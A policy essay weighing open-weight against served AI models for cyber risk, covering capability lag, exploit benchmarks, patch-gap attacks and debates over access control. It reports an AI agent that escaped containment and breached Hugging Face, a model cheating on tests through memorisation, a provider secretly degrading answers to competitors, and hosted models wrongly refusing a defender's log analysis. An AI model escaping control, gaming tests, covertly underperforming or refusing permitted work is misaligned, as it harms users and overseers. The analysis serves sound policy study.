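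SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. They don't require a developer to keep the ability to withdraw a model, and a developer can publish weights as long as it meets the same requirements as everyone else. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that went further, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies outside their control.

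Export controls, which the government used against Fable 5, are even less suited to published weights. US regulations generally exempt technology and software that the owner has made available to everyone without restriction. If a US company had already published its weights, Lutnick would have had little left to license, and a Chinese company such as Z.ai doesn't need his permission to publish.

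The US government has moved towards controlling the release of served models without a new law. After the June order, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before their general release in July. By August, the administration appeared to be considering how to regulate open-weight models, but any rule would have to take effect before the developer published the weights.

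## Does withholding help once a comparable open model exists?

Fable 5's refusal to write an exploit prevents an attack only if the person asking can't get the same help elsewhere. Since late August 2026, that person has been able to download GLM-5.3 or pay a hosting company to run it. The relevant risk is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools.

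A refusal has a marginal value in the same sense. Suppose 100 people ask a served model for help with an attack and it refuses them all. The refusal could stop all 100 if no other model can help, but it stops only ten if the other 90 switch to a free model that works just as well. Those ten would mostly be people who didn't know about the free model or didn't bother to set it up. So once an equivalent model is free to download, a server's refusal protects other people about as well as a local check does, even though nobody has tampered with the server.

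Switching to an open model may also save the attacker money. At the prices developers advertised in July, a long hacking test run by AISI cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Anthropic already applies this reasoning in its rules for Fable 5, which are stricter about finding flaws that no other widely available model can find. When OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss, they pointed out the main weakness of that reasoning, which is that many small additions can still make a large total.

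An open model can also add risk even if it is weaker than the best models that companies run on their own servers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single difficult task holds most cybercriminals back. They could gain more from a decent model that helps with many tasks and can be run in private than from a brilliant one they have to reach through Anthropic.

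### How far behind are open models?

How much a refusal helps depends largely on the capability lag, the time between the release of a leading served model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's July 2026 study measured this lag for hacking by taking the two open models most likely to be in the lead, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looking for the served models that did about as well.

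The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Someone technical with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight would normally take a specialist with more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

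The longer test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks its 32 steps would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, and on average GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

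That range describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from only a few simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. On the other hand, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

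AISI also warned against assuming that the lag would stay the same. In April, two served models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and it didn't know whether open models would follow.

Others have since measured the lag for newer models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures general ability. For each open model, it counts back from the day the weights were released to the day a publicly available served model first reached the same score. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports the US government's estimate for GLM-5.3.

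| Open model | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | US government, in AsiaOne |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days | Raschka |

The two figures for GLM-5.3 may disagree less than they seem to. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that the best open model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", or late March to late April. Counting back four months from GLM-5.3's release also gives late April. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so it depends heavily on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by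 3 December.

All of these figures start from the day a served model became available. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Z.ai at least partly answered the question AISI left open in July when it published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic then compared how well the two models built exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to the Donweb company blog. If the models were equally good and every attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. So on this test GLM-5.3 was roughly as good as the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

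Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside results are useful. Several come from ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome. For each flaw, a model gets the vulnerable code and its fix, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can, earning up to 16 points for what the exploit achieves. In July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. It later scored Kimi K3 at 32%. It gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%.

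That last figure appears in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report on a study by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute notes that CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. CAISI may have tested Mythos Preview differently, so the scores don't show that GLM-5.3 is better.

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, well below GLM-5.2. It submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings, mostly affecting how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, and the average rose to 8.34, ahead of Opus 4.8's 5.22. A tester who had stopped after the first run would have called GLM-5.3 harmless, but an attacker with a private copy can keep changing the settings for as long as necessary.

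With one attempt at each of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 could make the software run any code it chose in seven cases. Anthropic's *exploit evals* reports that Mythos Preview did this for 21 flaws, but across two versions of the test. The flaws were all public, so the models may have read about them in training, and the test left out the protections that surround this code in a real browser.

The gap is clearer on long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting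 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would put GLM-5.3 up to eight months behind on this kind of work.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. It had planted flaws in open-source programs, and in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code, which helps a model notice what has changed. Closed models also did this. Such memory would not help a model find flaws in a company's private software.

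Meanwhile, the best served models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than the one in the July study and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off for the test, both models broke into it in every run they completed. Nobody has reported an open model doing this, so a provider that refuses such work to the public is still withholding something. But refusing to build an exploit for a known browser flaw withholds much less than it did in April.

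### What is a head start worth?

If open models catch up within months, withholding a model only delays attackers from getting the same ability, but the delay can give defenders time to repair their software. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the project's members used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable one.

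However, that total counts flaws found and doesn't show how many had been fixed by August. People would also have found some of them without Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restrictions didn't cause the whole delay, because Z.ai needed time to train GLM-5.3 anyway. But they kept most attackers from using Mythos Preview in the meantime and made it harder for rivals to speed up their own work by distilling it.

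As a rough, invented example of how much the time could help, suppose critical software contains 10,000 flaws that a new model can find, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. After *t* months, the share of flaws left is 0.5^(*t*/3).

| Lag before the open model arrives | Share fixed | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 60% | About 4,000 |
| 7 months | About 80% | About 2,000 |
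| 10 months | About 90% | About 1,000 |

On these assumptions, cutting the lag from ten months to four leaves attackers with four times as many flaws to exploit. AISI's finding that the lag had shortened therefore matters, even though defenders in the example finish most of the work either way.

The example makes defense look easier than it is. Programmers keep introducing new flaws. If they added 500 a month and defenders fixed those at the same rate, about 2,900 flaws would remain after ten months instead of 1,000. A fix also helps only the people who install it. If one user in five never updates, fixing 90% of the flaws removes only 72% of attackers' opportunities, counting each flaw on each user's machine as one. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that is hard to update. An attacker may need only one remaining flaw, so 90% fewer flaws doesn't necessarily mean 90% fewer successful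 attacks.

A Lawfare article concludes that governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments instead tighten the security of their own and companies' systems. The figures on the lag support the forecast, at least for exploit building. But tightening security takes time, and withholding a model for a few months can provide some of that time.

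### When a fix gives the flaw away

The example also leaves out that a fix to open-source software is usually public before most people have installed it, and that anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. The time between publication and installation is called the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a skilled person a lot of time.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone. Epoch AI gave the model only what was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

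GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

For the most recent versions, the model had to combine a flaw from a published fix with an unpublished one. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

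The $1,000 is also what it costs to repeat the attack once everything works. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Chrome and never broke in, though the researchers don't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models.

They used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai, and described the work as a security exercise. None of those companies' safeguards intervened.

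The experiment shows a drawback to giving defenders a head start. Every flaw that Glasswing's members find leads to a fix, and when an open model is available, each published fix can temporarily put people who haven't updated in more danger. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days in the experiment. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time between test and final versions. They don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

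### Was the danger overstated?

In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who often writes about open models in his newsletter, argued that the warnings about Mythos had already proved exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, attacks would have increased faster than they already were, but without a sudden jump.

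Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October and quoted some of the warnings he had in mind. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe effects on economies, public safety and national security. Lambert treats claims like these as predictions that evidence can refute, which is fair.

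But GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what an open Mythos would have done in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Glasswing's members had been looking for flaws for more than four months. If that work did any good, an open Mythos in April would have caused more harm than GLM-5.3 did in September. A quiet September could mean that the danger was overstated or that the head start worked. A month is also a short trial, because attackers need time to build a new tool into their operations and victims may not notice a theft for months.

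A series of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, was then announced in what people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his earlier argument, but says he is nervous about it and is no security expert. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe.

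The October announcements are poor evidence of harm on their own. Defenders are often the first to find the vulnerabilities that get announced, and a fix may already exist, so a large rise in announcements could come from defenders using AI well. Lambert sees reports of overworked security teams the same way, as a sign of "the system working". He also uses Epoch AI's experiment to show that an attacker with an exploit is still many steps from a victim, since the attacker has to get Firefox users to visit the page.

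### Which models did the attackers use?

Stronger evidence of harm came in November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The timing fits with the release of GLM-5.3's weights in the last week of August.

However, the centre blamed both open models and illegal resellers of served ones for making attacks cheaper. It didn't say how much each had contributed, and the published figures don't show it. If most of the attackers were using resold access to Claude or ChatGPT, the rise would be a result of failed server control rather than open weights, and would call for a different remedy.

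Even the part of the rise that came from open models may not have come from GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 had been available since June and Kimi K3 came out soon after it. Leading open models arrive every month or two, so the effects of their releases overlap. The attacks also exploited no new kinds of weakness, which is slight evidence against GLM-5.3 being the source, because its main advance over earlier open models was in building exploits.

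Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had made a similar observation in mid-September. Attackers were clearly using AI to write convincing emails and copy websites, but there was no sign yet of a rise in attacks on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker hasn't had a chance to fix. Sanabria guessed that flaws several years old still worked well enough for attackers. This observation came three weeks after GLM-5.3's release, too early to rule out a later change.

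Published cases of individual attacks will also tend to involve served models, even if attackers mostly use open ones. Anthropic can publish a report when it catches someone misusing Claude, as it did about the espionage campaign in 2025, but no provider has records of how a private copy of GLM-5.3 is used. A finished exploit doesn't normally show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

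Nobody can attribute the rise to open weights without knowing how many of the attacks would have happened without them. That would take a large sample of cases in which investigators had identified the model, and some idea of what the attackers would have used instead. So far there are only scattered examples. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers, where the owner pays for the computing and investigators may later find the weights.

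## What do users gain by running a model themselves?

Safeguards on a server mainly protect other people from a model's users. But users may also want protection from the provider, which can read what they write, change the model, raise its price or close their accounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids these risks. People who use a model to write ransomware can avoid them in the same way, which makes the gains hard to separate from the dangers.

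### A defender whom the safeguards turned away

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team wanted to use AI models to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

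The team first sent the material, which contained real attack commands and exploits, to leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. The credentials in the log also never left the company.

The attacker was an agent built with OpenAI's technology that had escaped containment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. The analysis was already under way without that access, and a small firm with the same problem would probably wait longer for a response.

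Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before anyone attacks them. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) turns that advice into a guide. The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But its co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions". Hugging Face has a stake in this because its business is distributing open models.

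The disclosure omits the names of the served models and how long the refusals delayed the team. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify log analysis as benign. By that standard, a block like this is a mistake, and better screening could prevent some such mistakes. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that American companies should decide more carefully who gets which abilities instead of removing the safeguards.

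### Z.ai's case for small security teams

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it argued more broadly that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have tools like those of Glasswing's members. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, according to Axios. Attackers can study open-source software as easily as anyone else, and many of the volunteers who maintain it have no security staff.

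Z.ai's test results give this some support. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was behind at building exploits, with 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. A maintainer mostly needs to find flaws, while an attacker also has to exploit them, so on these figures GLM-5.3 compares better with Mythos 5 as a tool for defenders than as one for attackers. This advantage for defenders may be temporary, since open models are quickly getting better at building exploits too.

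However, Z.ai could have helped many maintainers without publishing the weights. It can use its own servers to run both its promised audits of open-source projects and the code auditing it planned to add to ZCode, its programming product. Publishing the weights also gives the model to people who don't want to show Z.ai their code or whom no programme would select, including small security teams and criminals. In June, Axios reported that security researchers were already worried about how cheap GLM-5.2 had made advanced hacking.

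### Private data and a model that stays the same

Privacy is the simplest reason to run a model locally. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) points out that a university can host an open-weight model without sending its data to any company, and can use the same hardware for other calculations. But it estimates that open models usually lag the leading models by six months to a year, and warns that theorists who had to rely only on open models would be at a disadvantage.

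This privacy depends on where the model runs. A hospital that sends patient records to a company hosting GLM-5.3 has to trust that company, just as it would have to trust Anthropic if it sent them to Claude. A hospital can also keep its records on site without open weights, because Google's protected hardware runs Gemini on the customer's premises. The hospital then relies on Google's promises and the chip's protections, but it doesn't need to change the model.

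Users who download a model can keep running it after its developer loses interest, goes bankrupt or receives a government order. That continuity is harder to get from a provider. A contract can fix the version and price of a hosted model for several years, but contracts did not keep Fable 5 running when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend it in June. A closed model on a disconnected machine would keep working after such an order, but providers offer that arrangement only to customers they trust.

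Owning the hardware also protects against price rises, but it isn't always cheaper. Suppose a suitable server costs $100,000 a year, including electricity and staff. At $4.40 per million output tokens, a price that hosting companies have charged for GLM-5.3, $100,000 would buy about 23 billion tokens, or 62 million a day (ignoring the smaller charge for input). An organisation that needs far fewer tokens would spend less by paying a host. It would still have some protection from price rises, because it could switch hosts and keep using the same model.

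### Research that needs the weights

Some research is impossible through an ordinary API. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that required a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and identified eight broad ways of using a model. Five were possible only with the weights, such as compressing a model or combining it with another. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internal calculations, mostly required the weights. The eighth was prompting, which was almost all that the researchers using closed models did.

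The 258 papers show how much less researchers can do with only an API, but not what share of research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed them. This limit affects safety research too. The Waterloo-led team could measure how easily tampering removed the safeguards from 21 models because it could tamper with their weights.

Researchers also use open-weight models for reasons that have little to do with looking inside them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among those from 2026 that used only one family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family. Half of these used Alibaba's Qwen, while the share using Meta's Llama had fallen since 2025. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing open weights. Dunivin concludes that the growth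 in open-weight use is due more to good Chinese models and to where researchers work than to a general shift towards open science.

Outsiders also can't check everything from the weights alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists independent auditing among the benefits of publishing weights, but acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training without the data and code, which developers often withhold.

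Developers could support more research without publishing a model's weights. Miller and colleagues note that an API could give researchers much more access to a model's internal workings, but that companies have commercial reasons to limit it. Özcan and colleagues, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that in future only verified users might get the weights of some models. Meta tried something similar with its first Llama model, and the weights leaked within two weeks. Researchers would therefore probably have to work on machines that the developer or a public body controlled. That would stop most leaks, but a developer that chose the researchers could keep out its critics.

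### The power to refuse

A provider that can refuse service to criminals can also refuse it to competitors, critics or whole countries. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases and export controls give a few companies and US agencies too much of this power. The June order came after the public dispute over Claude's military uses, and the article raises the possibility that officials could use safety measures to punish companies that displease them. It also predicts that some countries will choose Chinese models after seeing how easily the United States could cut off American ones.

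India had faced this problem before the order. Prakash (2026) wrote in April, in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, that the country was seeking "fair access" to Mythos to protect its critical infrastructure. In Prakash's view, relying on a proprietary model for national security was an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The Pentagon used the same reasoning against Anthropic, an American company.

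Providers can also have commercial reasons to refuse. Anthropic gave a safety reason for secretly worsening Fable 5's answers to people building leading AI models, but some of those people were potential competitors, and customers could not check Anthropic's motives. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) proposes a public research commons as an alternative, with enough computing power to work on the most advanced models in the open.

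Open weights only partly solve this problem. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of model downloads, found signs that market power was shifting to DeepSeek and Qwen. Someone who has downloaded Qwen can keep it, but still depends on Alibaba to publish the next version. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, or the Chinese government told it to stop, users would have a model that slowly fell behind newer ones.

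A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the power to refuse uses for good reasons. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but a developer can't hold a government to such a condition once the government has its own copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A small country gains independence by downloading a model, but a powerful state with its own data centres may gain more.

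### The Open-Weight Paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes argues that restricting open weights may make AI less safe. Few countries have the hardware to train a leading model, so the rest need open weights to have a model they control. If governments restrict those weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and foreign providers. Authorities would then see less of what people were doing, and the risk might not fall much.

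The claim about hardware has good support. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and graphics processors for rent in 30 of them. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but Gomes argues that a country using a foreign company's cheap API still depends on that company. The best open models need expensive machines, so for many countries independence would mean running a smaller model.

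The evidence that people turn elsewhere is less direct. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools they had banned. Both examples show people evading restrictions, but neither involves a restriction on weights, and neither shows how many people gave up. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether controlling one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. Limiting easy use could still prevent some harm, because some would-be attackers won't make the extra effort.

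The claim that restrictions would hide people's activity is the weakest part of the argument. The authorities already can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer. If a restriction led that person to switch to a served model, the provider could see more, while switching to another downloaded model wouldn't change what anyone could see. Visibility falls when strict safeguards on a served model drive people to an open one, as they did with Hugging Face. So the claim is a better argument against excessive refusals by providers than against limits on publishing weights.

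Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can undo the safeguards on closed models. In 2024, researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But unlike a developer that has published its weights, a provider can block this kind of fine-tuning.

Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce some serious risks, and wants open weights to run on chips that enforce licences. Those chips would create another off switch that a government could abuse. Gomes therefore suggests requiring several parties to approve a shutdown and making the rules expire unless those parties renew them. This would be harder to abuse than a system that one government controlled, but rival governments would have to agree to share control.

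### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the argument over open and closed models puts too much weight on the model. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and only the page behind the link is malicious. A model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could avoid helping only by refusing to write any email of that kind.

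Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a model to make two kinds of mistake: helping with harmful projects that look innocent and refusing innocent ones that look harmful. Both have happened since. The hackers who used Claude Code for espionage divided their attack into harmless-looking tasks, and Hugging Face's investigators couldn't get help because their material looked like an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm occurs, such as in email filters and lists of dangerous web addresses. If those defences work, it matters less whether a model's weights are public.

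They still see a role for the server. They say a provider can review an account's hundreds of queries, which is far easier than building a model that judges each one correctly. Someone who runs a model privately avoids this review. The paper makes an exception for material that is harmful whatever its purpose, such as sexual images of children, which they think models should refuse to produce.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Filtering specialised biology out of the training data is a good example of a measure in the model, because it doesn't depend on guessing the user's purpose.

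The two researchers returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which calls controls on who can get a model "brittle" because they depend on a single point of control. They prefer paying people to find and report software flaws, helping schools and hospitals test their systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help briefly.

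They also admit that governments have a poor record of paying for this kind of protection. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Better defences elsewhere would reduce the need for safeguards on models, but a hospital that doesn't yet have those defences is still exposed when a more capable model comes out.

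### People who never chose the risk

The people who gain privacy or independence by downloading a model are usually not the people harmed by its misuse. Özcan and colleagues argue that each new open-weight release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public", at least until developers have better safeguards and shared standards.

Sexual deepfakes show the problem most clearly. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said it was hard to overstate how much open weights help safety research and spread power. But Casper also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which says offenders prefer open models for making sexual images of children because the models run offline and without moderation. Running a model offline gives these offenders the same privacy it gives a hospital's patients. Lambert, who usually defends open models, accepts in Interconnects' *Claude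 Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open image models have already made non-consensual deepfakes possible.

Refusals can also harm people who had no say in them. While Hugging Face was looking for a model it could use to analyze its logs without being refused, it didn't yet know whether the intruder had reached its customers' data. A fair comparison would count both the people attackers harmed because a model was available and the people defenders failed to protect because one wasn't.

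Nobody has good figures for either group. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer these benefits from research on open science and open-source software. Researchers could measure how quickly vetted programmes admit small organisations and how many they turn away. If approval took an hour, the argument from Hugging Face's experience would be much weaker.

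Better figures wouldn't fully settle whether to publish a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits may outweigh the risks when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that even this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to have especially strong reasons before restricting companies that haven't caused the harm themselves, which favours publishing the weights when the evidence is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it, which in the same situation favours keeping the weights on a server.
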